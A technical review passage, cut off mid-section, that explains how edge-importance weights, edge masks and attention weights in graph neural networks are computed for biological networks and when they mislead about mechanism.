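# Edge-importance weights as explanations in graph neural networks for biology: what they show about mechanism and when they mislead

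## Biological networks, graph neural networks and the meanings of an edge weight

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by edges. It updates a numerical representation of each node by combining messages from the node's neighbours, then computes its predictions from these representations. Biologists use GNNs because much of their data comes as networks, such as proteins that bind each other, genes that regulate other genes, and drugs linked to targets and diseases. A trained GNN may predict that a gene contributes to a disease, that an existing drug would help with another illness, or that a patient has a particular diagnosis.

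Such a prediction comes without reasons, so researchers often compute an edge-importance weight for each edge, a number meant to measure how much that edge matters to the prediction. They keep the edges with the highest weights (the salient edges), draw the small network that these form (the explanation subgraph), and look in it for a biological mechanism, the causal process in the cell or organism behind the disease or the drug's effect. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning in Bioinformatics*, present GNNs as a way to narrow the search for worthwhile experiments by picking out influential nodes and critical interactions. But a reader can't tell from the drawing what each edge originally recorded, or which of several different numbers "weight" refers to.

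### What an edge records

In a protein-protein interaction network, the nodes are proteins, and an edge often means something looser than physical contact. The basic edge in STRING, a database that combines evidence on protein pairs from many sources, is a "functional association", which *The STRING database in 2025* (Szklarczyk, Nastou and colleagues, 2024) defines as two proteins contributing to a common function. This includes proteins that bind each other, regulate each other, or even work against each other within one process. The evidence may be a laboratory assay, correlated expression of the two genes, or frequent mention of the two names together in papers. Functional edges have no direction or type. STRING also offers a network of physical contacts and shared complexes and, since version 12.5, a regulatory network with directed edges.

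Maps of physical protein interactions can include many indirect pairs and still lack many direct contacts. Lambourne, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping*, checked the public record for yeast, one of the most intensively studied organisms. They found about 200,000 listed protein pairs, against an estimated 20,000 to 40,000 direct contacts. Most of the excess probably comes from affinity purification, which pulls a protein out of the cell along with whatever is attached to it and so cannot separate a direct partner from another member of a large complex. Only about 5% of the listed pairs belong to datasets of high-quality direct contacts, and these validated pairs cover between a quarter and a half of the estimated total. For humans, *Precision Medicine Through Network Language* estimates the coverage at under 20%. Importance methods rank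 only the edges in the graph, so an unrecorded interaction will never appear in an explanation, however much it matters in the cell.

Most databases also pool interactions across the whole body. *A tissue-specific atlas of protein–protein associations enables prioritization of candidate disease genes* (Laman Trip, van Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) used protein abundance in 7,811 human biopsies to estimate that over 25% of protein associations are specific to a tissue. One common remedy is to keep only the proteins in a reference network whose genes are active in a given cell type. *Contextual AI models for single-cell protein biology* describes 156 cell-type networks made this way from one reference network. This method removes nodes but keeps every edge between the remaining proteins, whether or not they interact in that cell type. Laman Trip and colleagues also found that gene expression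 explained only a minority of the differences between tissues.

A gene regulatory network links transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower gene activity, to the genes they control. Its edges run from regulator to target and ideally have a sign, positive for activation and negative for repression. In principle, this is the most causal of the networks. Biologists first built such networks by disturbing one component and measuring what happened to another (Maizels and Briscoe, 2026, *Gene regulatory networks*). Genome-scale versions mostly come from statistical inference instead. An algorithm typically draws an edge when the expression of a transcription factor and that of a gene are associated across samples or cells (*SignifiKANTE*). Two genes controlled by a third can show this association even if neither regulates the other. In the independent benchmarks that Maizels and Briscoe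 review, these methods often did no better than simple baselines or random guessing.

The task is hard because, by their calculation, ten genes have 100 possible directed interactions, counting those of a gene with itself, while deleting each gene in turn yields only 11 experimental conditions (ten deletions and the unaltered cell). Even someone who had tested all 100 interactions and was 95% sure of each would be only 0.6% sure of the whole network. A fixed graph also leaves out the timing and feedback that the real system's behaviour depends on.

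Edge signs can be unreliable too. Müller-Dott, Tsirvouli and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the coverage of regulons from high-confidence prior knowledge*, turned the CollecTRI collection into a signed network with 43,175 edges for 1,186 transcription factors. They took each sign from published references where available, then from the factor's other targets, and labelled the remaining edges as activation. They report assigning 19,541 signs from references and 1,904 from other targets, which would leave about half of the edges labelled as activation by default. They also warn that a factor can bind near a gene without changing its expression.

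Biomedical knowledge graphs mix many kinds of node and edge. PrimeKG, described in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, has 129,375 nodes and 4,050,249 undirected edges of 30 types. Few of these edges describe molecular events. More than a third record that a protein is present in some part of the body, and another third link two drugs. Links between proteins make up 7.9%, and links between a disease and a protein 2%. An edge between a drug and a disease may represent an approved use, an off-label use or a contraindication, so anyone who ignores edge types could mistake a contraindication for a treatment. *CellAwareGNN* adds that current knowledge graphs generally lack detail about cell types. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* (Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim, 2026) points out that the underlying databases combine experimental, curated, text-mined and predicted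 content, often without marking the difference in a form that a GNN can use.

In brain connectivity graphs, the nodes are brain regions, and researchers usually compute a separate graph for each person from a scan. A structural edge estimates how strongly nerve fibres connect two regions, but it doesn't show which way signals travel or whether they excite or inhibit. A functional edge is typically the correlation between the activity of two regions over time. It can be positive or negative, but it has no direction, and a third region that drives both can produce it even if the two aren't directly connected. A negative correlation does not establish that one region inhibits the other, so its sign can't be read like the sign of a regulatory edge.

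### How a GNN uses the edges

*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme, now known as message passing. Each layer of the network carries out three steps, which a single formula can hold:

$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}_{j \in N(i)}\ \mathrm{MSG}\big(h_i^{(l-1)}, h_j^{(l-1)}, r_{ij}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers that represents node $i$ after layer $l$, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $r_{ij}$ describes the relation between $i$ and $j$. The initial $h_i^{(0)}$ holds the node's input data, such as a gene's expression level. In each layer, MSG first computes a message for each edge from the representations of its two nodes. AGG then pools the messages that arrive at node $i$, for instance by adding them, and UPDATE combines the pooled message with the node's previous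 representation to give the new one.

Each layer adds information from one step further away to a node's representation, so after three layers it contains information from nodes three steps away. An edge can therefore influence the prediction for a gene that it isn't connected to. When the prediction is for a whole graph, such as one patient's brain network, a final readout step pools the representations of all the nodes.

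In many common layers, the message is the neighbour's representation multiplied by a coefficient $c_{ij}$ and by a matrix that all edges share, and these layers differ mainly in how they set $c_{ij}$. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sets $c_{ij}$ to 1 for every neighbour, adds up the neighbours' representations and passes the total, together with the node's own representation, through a small neural network. GIN uses a sum rather than a mean because a mean keeps only proportions, so a gene with one active and one inactive neighbour would look the same as a gene with ten of each.

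The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, scales each message by the number of edges at both ends. A node's number of edges is its degree, and a node of very high degree is a hub. For an unweighted graph the coefficient is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)}}$$

where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$; the 1 is there because the GCN also connects each node to itself. Take a gene with three neighbours. A message from a neighbour that has no other edges gets the coefficient $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 2} \approx 0.35$. A message from a hub with 99 edges gets $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 100} = 0.05$, a seventh as much. That gap comes from counting edges and owes nothing to training or to the disease in question. In a GIN both coefficients would be 1. A third common layer, the graph attention network (GAT), computes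 its coefficients from the representations of the nodes themselves, with parameters that it learns in training.

Because degree enters the computation so early, its sources matter. Some proteins do have many partners, and Allemailem and colleagues name p53 and AKT as hubs central to cell survival. Attention from researchers also creates hubs in the data. In *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024) pooled 41,862 studies into a human network with 471,693 interactions among 17,865 proteins, or about 53 edges per protein. A protein's degree correlated with how often experimenters had used it as bait to find partners (r = 0.57). They then simulated a cell in which no proteins interact, gave the simulated experiments a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,700, and tested each protein as often as real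 laboratories had. The resulting network was still long-tailed, with a few hubs and many sparsely connected proteins. *State of the interactomes* compared published networks and found a correlation of 0.80 between the number of networks that include a gene and the number of papers that cite it. The correlation was 0.48 among purely experimental networks.

### Four numbers called an edge weight

The first number a reader is likely to see on an edge is a database's confidence score. In STRING, this score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely an association is to be correct, given the evidence. Szklarczyk and colleagues explain that the database calibrates its evidence against pathway maps from KEGG, a curated collection. A score of 0.9 therefore means that the association is probably real, not that the two proteins bind tightly. It isn't an importance weight either, because STRING assigns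 it before anyone trains a model or chooses a disease.

An attention weight is a coefficient that a GAT computes for each incoming edge of a node and uses in making its prediction. The weights are normalised to sum to 1 over the node's neighbours, so a weight of 0.2 is large for a node with fifty neighbours and small for a node with two.

An edge mask is a learned set of numbers between 0 and 1, one per edge, that scale the edges or their messages. The best-known version, *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), learns a mask for a model that is already trained and stays frozen. It adjusts the mask so that the weakened graph still yields the model's prediction, while a penalty favours a small mask. A method that works on a trained model is called a post hoc explainer. A self-explainable GNN instead learns the mask during its own training and predicts from the part of the graph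 that the mask selects.

A gradient attribution starts from the derivative of the model's output with respect to an edge, which is how fast the output would change if the edge became slightly stronger or weaker. Unlike the other three numbers, it can be negative, when strengthening the edge would lower the score. Ying and colleagues distrust plain gradients on graphs because an edge is either present or absent, and the gradient can be very large over a very small interval between the two. Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as a graph with all edge weights at zero, to its actual value, and multiplies each input's average gradient along the way by the distance that input moved. The attributions then add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the actual input and on the baseline. The baseline is the weak point because, as Allemailem and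 colleagues note, nothing in biology obviously corresponds to one, and equally defensible choices can change which nodes come out as important.

A single edge could have a confidence of 0.95, an attention weight of 0.1, a mask value of 0.8 and a gradient attribution of −0.02 without contradiction. These quantities can also be combined. Kipf and Welling allow weighted edges in the input graph, so a modeller may use STRING's confidence scores as the weights. The mask of Ying and colleagues multiplies the input edge, and if someone then ranks edges by that product, a poorly documented interaction will rank low partly for that reason. A figure legend that reads "edge width shows weight" doesn't specify which quantity is drawn or whether it includes the confidence score.

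### What an edge weight might answer

People use edge-importance weights to try to answer at least three different questions: what the model's output depends on, which interactions predict the label in the data, and which interactions cause the phenotype (the observable trait or disease).

Anyone with the trained model can investigate what its output depends on by changing the graph and rerunning the model. This may not reveal much about which interactions are predictive, because two edges often contain the same information and a model can rely on either. Finding the predictive interactions requires held-out data and usually more than one trained model. Identifying causes requires intervening in a living system, which no calculation on the trained model can replace. For such interventions, Allemailem and colleagues point to experiments that disable genes with CRISPR, a gene-editing method,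 and to Perturb-seq, which measures how gene expression in single cells responds to such a change.

A small invented network illustrates the remaining terms. Gene T has three neighbours, A, B and H. Each gene has one input feature, which is 1 if earlier studies have linked the gene to the disease and 0 if they haven't. The feature is 1 for A and B and 0 for H. The model adds up the features of T's neighbours and classifies T as a disease gene if the total is at least 1. Here the total is 2, so it does.

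Salient edges are sufficient if they preserve the prediction when all other edges are removed, and necessary if removing them changes the prediction. The edge A–T is sufficient because the total is still 1 without the other edges. It is not necessary, because removing it leaves B–T and the total is again 1. The pair A–T and B–T is both sufficient and necessary. If the model instead required a total of 2, each of these edges would be necessary and neither would be sufficient alone. In the original model, a test that removes only single edges would find none of them important, even though the prediction depends entirely on these two. Researchers call a numerical score based on such removals fidelity.

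Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how well it agrees with curated knowledge or what people already believe. Suppose H is a famous signalling protein that textbooks place directly upstream of T. Biologists will find an explanation that highlights H–T plausible, but it is unfaithful because the model gives the same answer with or without that edge. The explanation that keeps A–T and B–T is faithful, though biologists may find it less interesting.

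It may also be wrong about the disease. Perhaps researchers looked for new disease genes among the partners of known ones, so having such partners predicts the label well, while in the patient's cells H causes the damage by acting on T. Testing this would require blocking the contact between H and T and checking whether the phenotype changes. This model gives no reason to run that experiment, because H contributes zero to the sum.

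## Edge masks fitted to a trained model

Ying and colleagues' GNNExplainer fits edge masks to a trained model, and many later methods keep most of its steps.

### GNNExplainer step by step

Suppose a three-layer model has classified gene $v$ as a disease gene. Nodes more than three steps away can't have influenced this prediction, so GNNExplainer works only on the computation graph, the part of the network within three steps of $v$. Ying and colleagues expect computation graphs to be fairly small, but in a protein network with around 50 edges per protein, three steps can reach most of the network.

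The goal is to find a small subgraph $G_S$ of the computation graph that carries as much information as possible about the prediction $Y$. If we leave the node features aside, the measure is the mutual information

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in a probability distribution. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The first term is constant because the model is frozen. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the second term, the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains when the model receives only $G_S$.

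Low entropy means the model is confident, but possibly in a different class from the one it originally predicted. To explain why the model chose a particular class $\hat{y}$, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with the cross-entropy $-\log P(\hat{y} \mid G_S)$, which is small only if that class keeps a high probability. Software usually implements this version.

Trying every subgraph is impossible, since 40 edges already give over a trillion of them. The method therefore allows fractional edges. Formally, it treats $G_S$ as a random graph in which each edge is present with its own probability, independently of the others, and looks for the probabilities that minimise the average entropy. Computing this average would again mean running the model on a huge number of graphs. Ying and colleagues instead run it once on the average graph, where each edge's weight equals its probability. In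 symbols, they replace

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid G = G_S)\big] \quad\text{with}\quad H\big(Y \mid G = \mathbb{E}[G_S]\big)$$

This step assumes convexity. They use Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a function to the function of an average when the function is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards. They concede that the assumption fails for neural networks, and rely on their experience that the procedure often reaches good explanations anyway. Even if the assumption held, the inequality wouldn't help much. They call the function of the average an upper bound on the average of the function, but for a convex function it is a lower bound, so a small value doesn't guarantee a small average.

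What remains is an ordinary optimisation problem. Each edge gets an unrestricted number $M_{ij}$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns into a mask value $m_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The explainer multiplies every edge by its mask value and uses gradient descent to adjust the $M_{ij}$ so as to reduce

$$L = -\log P(\hat{y} \mid \text{masked graph}) + \alpha \sum_{ij} m_{ij} + \frac{\beta}{|E|} \sum_{ij} H(m_{ij})$$

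where $|E|$ is the number of edges. The size penalty, with coefficient $\alpha$, charges for all the edge weight that remains. In the entropy penalty, with coefficient $\beta$, $H(m_{ij})$ is highest at a mask value of 0.5, so this term pushes values towards 0 or 1. After the last step, a threshold removes the low values. GNNExplainer can also fit a mask on the node features at the same time, in which case an edge's value may depend on which features that second mask has suppressed.

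### What the default settings do

Many researchers run GNNExplainer through the PyTorch Geometric library. In version 2.5.0, *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer* sets 100 steps of the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.01, $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 1$. The mask values start close to 0.5, with small random differences that shrink as the number of nodes grows. The code also assigns zero to any edge with no gradient at the first step, which excludes edges outside the computation graph.

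These numbers have different effects on small and large graphs because the code sums the size penalty over the edges but averages the entropy penalty. The size penalty pushes every mask value down with a constant force of 0.005. The entropy penalty adds a force of $\frac{1}{|E|}\log\frac{m}{1-m}$, which pushes values above 0.5 up and values below 0.5 down. At $m = 0.6$, this force is about 0.02 in a graph of 20 edges, four times that of the size penalty, but 0.0002 in a graph of 2,000 edges, a twenty-fifth of that of the size penalty. The documentation recommends adjusting the size coefficient to the average node degree, and a user who doesn't adjust it gets a different kind of explanation for a sparse pathway than for a dense interactome.

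Mask values also depend on the number of optimisation steps. While a gradient keeps its sign, Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 shift $M_{ij}$ by about 1. That takes a mask value from 0.5 to about 0.73 or 0.27. An example in PyTorch Geometric's *Explaining Graph Neural Networks* uses 200 steps, which widens the range to about 0.12 to 0.88. A value of 0.7 may therefore mean only that optimisation stopped while the value was still rising towards 1.

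The DIG library uses the same number of steps and learning rate as PyTorch Geometric but sets both penalty coefficients to 0.001, which makes its entropy coefficient a thousand times smaller. Readers therefore can't tell which procedure "We used GNNExplainer with default settings" refers to unless the authors also name the library.

In PyTorch Geometric, the user must also choose whether to explain the "model" or the "phenomenon". The "model" setting fits the mask to the model's prediction, while the "phenomenon" setting fits it to a label that the user supplies. Both settings fit the mask using the same frozen model, so choosing "phenomenon" doesn't turn the result into evidence about cells.

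### Two redundant edges

A small constructed example shows what the fit does when two edges carry the same information. Let a model's output before the final sigmoid (the logit) be

$$\text{logit} = 6 \cdot \min(1,\ m_1 + m_2) - 3$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the mask values of two edges. With both edges present, the logit is 3 and the predicted probability of disease is 0.953. With either edge alone, it is still 0.953. With neither, it falls to 0.047. Protein complexes could easily create such a situation, because a gene linked to several members of one complex may receive much the same message from each.

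Deleting either edge alone changes nothing, as with A–T and B–T in the earlier gene network. The plain gradient on the full graph is also zero for both edges, because the sum $m_1 + m_2$ is well above the point where the minimum takes effect.

We now fit a mask with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Keeping both edges gives a loss of 0.149, of which 0.049 is cross-entropy and 0.1 is the size penalty. Keeping one edge gives a loss of 0.099. Keeping half of each gives the same cross-entropy but a loss of 0.168, because the entropy penalty is at its maximum. The loss is lowest when the mask keeps exactly one edge, and either edge works equally well. Gradient descent ends at (1, 0) if the mask starts at (0.52, 0.49), and at (0, 1) if it starts at (0.49, 0.52).

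Integrated gradients starts with both edge weights at zero and raises them together. Each edge has a gradient of 6 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average gradient, and its attribution, is 3. The two attributions add up to 6, which is the rise in the logit from −3 to 3.

| Method | Edge 1 | Edge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit when the edge is deleted | 0 | 0 |
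| Gradient on the full graph | 0 | 0 |
| Penalised mask, started at (0.52, 0.49) | 1 | 0 |
| Penalised mask, started at (0.49, 0.52) | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from an empty graph | 3 | 3 |

All of these rows are correct, but each method measures something different. A reader who sees only the third row would conclude that the second edge is irrelevant. With PyTorch Geometric's default coefficients, both mask values can also rise towards 1. This happens if both start clearly above 0.5, because in a graph with only these two edges the entropy penalty soon outweighs the size penalty. In this example, the random start alone determines which interaction would appear in the figure. A later section covers how much mask values vary between restarts in real networks.

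The example also shows the problem with the average graph. At mask values of (0.5, 0.5), the total edge weight is 1 and the cross-entropy is 0.049. If each edge were independently present with probability 0.5, both would be missing a quarter of the time, and the average cross-entropy would be 0.80. Even though the loss here is convex, as Jensen's inequality requires, the single run on the average graph badly understates the average loss.

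### What a mask value measures

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) identifies when GNNExplainer is equivalent to a much simpler method. For a model with a single linear layer, the paper proves that the subgraph with the highest mutual information consists of exactly those edges that push the output towards the predicted class. For deeper models, it considers one edge at a time. If strengthening the edge raises the output at every weight between 0 and 1, the best mask value is 1. If strengthening it always lowers the output, the best value is 0. In both cases, the best value depends only on the sign of the gradient.

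They tested this with a baseline called Positive Gradients, which gives an edge a 1 if its gradient is positive and a 0 otherwise. In one experiment, a single-layer model had to decide whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours in a graph where most nodes were grey. The masks from GNNExplainer and the baseline had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means they are proportional. In a harder task, a four-layer model predicted how many steps separated a node from the nearest infected one, and the similarity was 0.85. The baseline thus recovered most of what GNNExplainer's optimisation produced, using one backward pass through the model.

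The theorem for deeper models requires that the gradient keep its sign as the edge weight changes. He and colleagues checked this on eight real datasets with three common architectures of one to five layers. The gradient changed sign for only a small percentage of edges when the models classified single nodes, but for almost all edges when they classified whole graphs. The masks still resembled the baseline to some extent, which He and colleagues attribute to the penalties, but the theorem gives little support for reading masks this way in whole-graph tasks, such as diagnosing a patient from a brain network. The theory also treats each edge separately, so it doesn't cover cases like the two redundant edges.

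These results show that a mask value can't be read as an effect size. Without penalties, an edge that adds 5 to the logit and an edge that adds 0.5 both end up with a mask value of 1. With a size penalty, an edge stays in the mask only if it improves the cross-entropy by more than the penalty it adds, and that improvement depends on how confident the model already is. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and no entropy penalty, an edge that adds 0.5 to the logit stays only if the predicted probability is below 0.99. The same interaction, with the same effect on the logit, could therefore appear in the explanation for a borderline patient but not for one the model classifies with near certainty.

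A high mask value usually marks an edge that supports the prediction, but a low value can mean either that the edge has no effect or that it works against the prediction. In the red and blue task, GNNExplainer gave a score of zero both to edges to neighbours of the opposing colour and to edges to grey ones. In the same way, an explanation of a disease prediction could miss an interaction with a protective gene. He and colleagues addressed this for two-class problems by fitting a second mask with the other class as the target and subtracting it from the first. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the raw gradients, signs included.

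A mask value near 1 therefore means only that, at the point where this fit stopped, weakening the edge would have raised the cross-entropy by more than it reduced the penalties. The mask does not show whether another edge could have taken its place.

### Learning one explainer for many predictions

GNNExplainer fits a new mask for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train one small neural network, shared across all predictions, that calculates the mask. This method is PGExplainer. For each edge, the network takes the representations of the edge's two nodes from the last layer of the trained model, plus that of the target node if the task is to classify a node, and returns a number $\omega_{ij}$. During training, the method converts this number into a random edge weight

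$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random draw between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a "temperature". At a low temperature, nearly every draw is close to 0 or 1, and $\sigma(\omega_{ij})$ is the probability of a 1. The formula keeps the randomness in $\epsilon$, so gradients can still pass through to $\omega_{ij}$. The training objective compares the model's outputs on the sampled graphs with its original outputs, summed over all the predictions in the training set, along with size and entropy penalties like those of GNNExplainer.

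Once trained, PGExplainer can explain a new prediction in a single pass. Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer, which helps when someone wants explanations for thousands of genes. But PGExplainer's score for an edge partly reflects how useful similar edges were for other predictions, so an edge could score highly because its type usually matters, even if it contributed little to the prediction being explained.

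Sharing also changes what happens to redundant edges. If the two source nodes in the constructed example have identical representations, the network must give both edges the same value, so one can't be arbitrarily favoured over the other. Because the method samples graphs, some samples can lack both edges, which produces a high loss. With a size penalty of 0.05 on each edge's probability and no entropy penalty, the best shared probability is about 0.98, so both edges would appear in the explanation. In a real network two genes seldom have identical neighbourhoods, so their representations will differ and the protection is weaker.

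Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) developed GraphMask for language tasks with this kind of problem in mind. In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, they call it hindsight bias, meaning that a search that is given the answer finds some minimal set of edges that reproduces it, even though the model used many more. To demonstrate this, they built star-shaped graphs with coloured edges and had a model predict whether one colour outnumbered another, for example whether there were more black edges than blue. The correct explanation contains all the black and blue edges, because the model must count both, but a single black edge is enough to reproduce the answer "more black".

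GNNExplainer found only 16.8% of the relevant edges, though every edge it selected was relevant. An exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient set found 16.7%. GraphMask found all of the relevant edges, and 98.8% of the edges it selected were relevant. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues fitted GraphMask separately to each example instead of training it across many, it found only 26.2% of the relevant edges, so most of the improvement comes from sharing the explainer across predictions. Integrated gradients, which needs no training, found 93.5% of the relevant edges, and 88.3% of the edges it selected were relevant.

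GraphMask also has one gate per edge in every layer, so it can show that an interaction matters in the first round of message passing but not in the second. A small network sets each gate using only the message and the representations available to the original model at that layer. PGExplainer instead uses final-layer representations, which already contain information from the whole computation.

A closed gate doesn't delete the message. It replaces it with a learned baseline $b^{(k)}$, a fixed list of numbers for layer $k$:

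$$\tilde{m}_{ij}^{(k)} = z_{ij}^{(k)}\, m_{ij}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{ij}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

Here $m_{ij}^{(k)}$ is the original message and $z_{ij}^{(k)}$ is the gate, 1 for open and 0 for closed. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose to replace messages rather than remove them because a model trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when most of them vanish, so an edge might be needed only to keep the number of messages normal. A closed gate therefore means only that a standard message would do as well, not that the edge contributes nothing.

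With GraphMask, the user sets a tolerance for how far the output may drift, and training minimises the number of open gates within that tolerance, so GraphMask also has no fixed trade-off between size and accuracy. The gates can reach exactly zero, which removes a message completely, whereas a GNNExplainer mask value of 0.05 still lets some of it through. TxGNN, a drug-repurposing model discussed further in the section on thresholds, uses GraphMask for its explanations.

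### Masks with uncertainty

*BetaExplainer* (Sloneker, Patel and colleagues, 2024) replaces each edge's single mask value with a Beta distribution, which also represents uncertainty about the edge's importance. Beta distributions cover the numbers between 0 and 1 and have two shape parameters. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.08, so the second represents much less uncertainty. The method starts from a prior distribution chosen to favour low importance. At each step it draws a mask, runs the frozen model on the masked graph, measures the divergence between the new and original outputs, and updates the two parameters of every edge.

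Single-cell gene expression data, which contain many zeros, were one motivation for BetaExplainer. Sloneker and colleagues simulated 100 genes in two cell types, with 1,000 cells of each, and set 25% or 50% of the values to zero. They gave the model a graph that joined genes with a correlation of at least 0.35, so it contained both true and false regulatory edges and missed some true ones. BetaExplainer improved accuracy over existing methods on these sparse datasets, and its explanations were more faithful on five of the study's seven simulated datasets.

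However, they chose the learning rate, the number of steps and the shape parameters using results that included accuracy against the true edges. A biologist with real data doesn't know the true edges, so they can't tune the method this way.

BetaExplainer's uncertainty covers only how an edge affects one trained model, not whether the interaction exists or whether a retrained model would use it. Like GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, BetaExplainer also assumes that edges are independent. Independent distributions can't express the right summary of the redundant pair, which is "at least one of these two".

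### Masks that favour paths

Drug-repurposing researchers usually want a connected chain, such as a drug that binds a protein involved in a process that goes wrong in a disease, but an edge mask may return scattered pieces. *A case-based explainable graph neural network framework for mechanistic drug repositioning* (Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced DBR-X, which adds a preference for connected chains to the objective.

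DBR-X first finds 15 drugs whose types of connections in a knowledge graph are similar to those of the new drug. It notes which kinds of chains link these drugs to the diseases they treat (such as drug to gene to pathway to disease), then collects all chains of the same kinds that start from the new drug, up to three steps long. These chains form a smaller graph, on which a GNN ranks candidate diseases. To explain a prediction, DBR-X freezes the GNN and fits an edge mask using an objective with two main terms, plus size and entropy penalties. One main term penalises changes in the disease's representation, and the other rewards edges that lie on high-scoring paths, with a preference for nodes of moderate degree. A shortest-path procedure then extracts the top-ranked chains.

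For Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the model predicted bitolterol, an asthma drug, as a treatment. The top path ran through the drug's target, the β2-adrenergic receptor, and the process that removes this receptor from the cell surface. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues cite literature showing that drugs of this class can increase muscle mass, so the path is at least a sensible hypothesis.

They also compared the masks with 20 cases from DrugMechDB, a hand-curated collection of drug mechanisms. DBR-X ranked the curated edges more accurately than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and an earlier path-based method on the same subgraphs, which they attribute to its preference for nodes of moderate degree. That preference is part of the explainer, so the mask would favour paths that avoid hubs even if the underlying GNN relies on them, as it may well do. The candidate graph also contains only chains modelled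 on known treatments, so some resemblance to textbook mechanisms is present before the mask is fitted.

Two other tests give more direct evidence about the model. Removing the highest-ranked edges changed the disease's representation sharply, and keeping only those edges largely preserved it. The earlier path-based method showed similar but weaker effects in both tests. Adding random edges to the graph left the mask values fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.85 between the original and new masks. These results suggest that the path term doesn't simply override the model, but they don't separate its influence from the prediction term's. Fitting the same mask without the path term and checking which edges keep their values would separate the two.

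### Edges that act together

Edges can form a unit because of how the model combines them, not only because they lie on the same path. Ying and colleagues gave the example of an edge that matters only when another path closes a cycle with it, and noted that no sum of individual contributions can capture this.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, base an explainer called SeeExplainer on such joint effects. Their example is a nitro group, which loses its chemical meaning if its bonds are scored separately. The method first divides the graph into groups of nodes. In a graph of n nodes, it takes the √n nodes with the highest degrees as centres, assigns the other nodes to them by a breadth-first search, and splits the groups further according to their edge density. It then removes each group in turn, and includes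 the group in the explanation if the output falls by more than it does on average when a single edge is removed. Chen and colleagues report better explanations than earlier methods on several graph classification datasets.

Applying this to protein networks would raise two problems. The grouping depends only on the graph's layout, so in a human interactome of 17,865 proteins it would start from the 134 largest hubs, many of which have a high degree partly because they have been studied heavily. Comparing a group with an average single edge also favours large groups, because removing more edges tends to have a larger effect.

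There is a more basic difficulty in defining a joint effect. Chen and colleagues describe a group whose contribution exceeds the sum of its edges' contributions, and they measure contributions by removal. The redundant pair fits this description, since removing either edge lowers the logit by 0 and removing both lowers it by 6. Now consider two edges that need each other:

$$\text{logit} = 6 \cdot m_1 m_2 - 3$$

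Removing either edge lowers the logit by 6, and so does removing both. The joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, 12, even though neither edge has any effect without the other. Adding edges to an empty graph instead reverses the results for the two cases. A paper that reports "synergy" between interactions therefore needs to specify whether it removed or added edges.

A mask started near 0.5 handles the second case well and keeps both edges. But it also keeps both if they contribute independently, as in $3m_1 + 3m_2 - 3$ with the penalties used above, so a pair of high values doesn't reveal which situation applies. For two edges $a$ and $b$ one can find out by running the model four times and calculating

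$$I_{ab} = f(G) - f(G \setminus a) - f(G \setminus b) + f(G \setminus \{a,b\})$$

where $f$ is the logit and $G \setminus a$ is the graph without edge $a$. The result is −6 for the redundant pair, +6 for the pair that need each other, and 0 for the independent pair. Checking every pair among 20 salient edges takes 211 runs of the model, which is cheap. Pairs won't reveal everything, since three interchangeable edges give zero for each pair as long as the third is present. All triples among the 20 would take another 1,140 runs, and for larger groups it becomes necessary to choose in advance which ones to test, for instance the edges from one gene to the members of a known complex.

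## Attention weights read as edge importance

A GAT computes an attention weight for every edge, and many biological studies read these weights directly as edge importance, without a separate explainer. Unlike a fitted mask, the weights are part of the computation that produces the model's output, but an edge's influence also depends on the message it carries and on what later layers do with that message.

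### One score from many weights

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, first give each neighbour $j$ of node $i$ a score and then turn the scores into weights:

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top [W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

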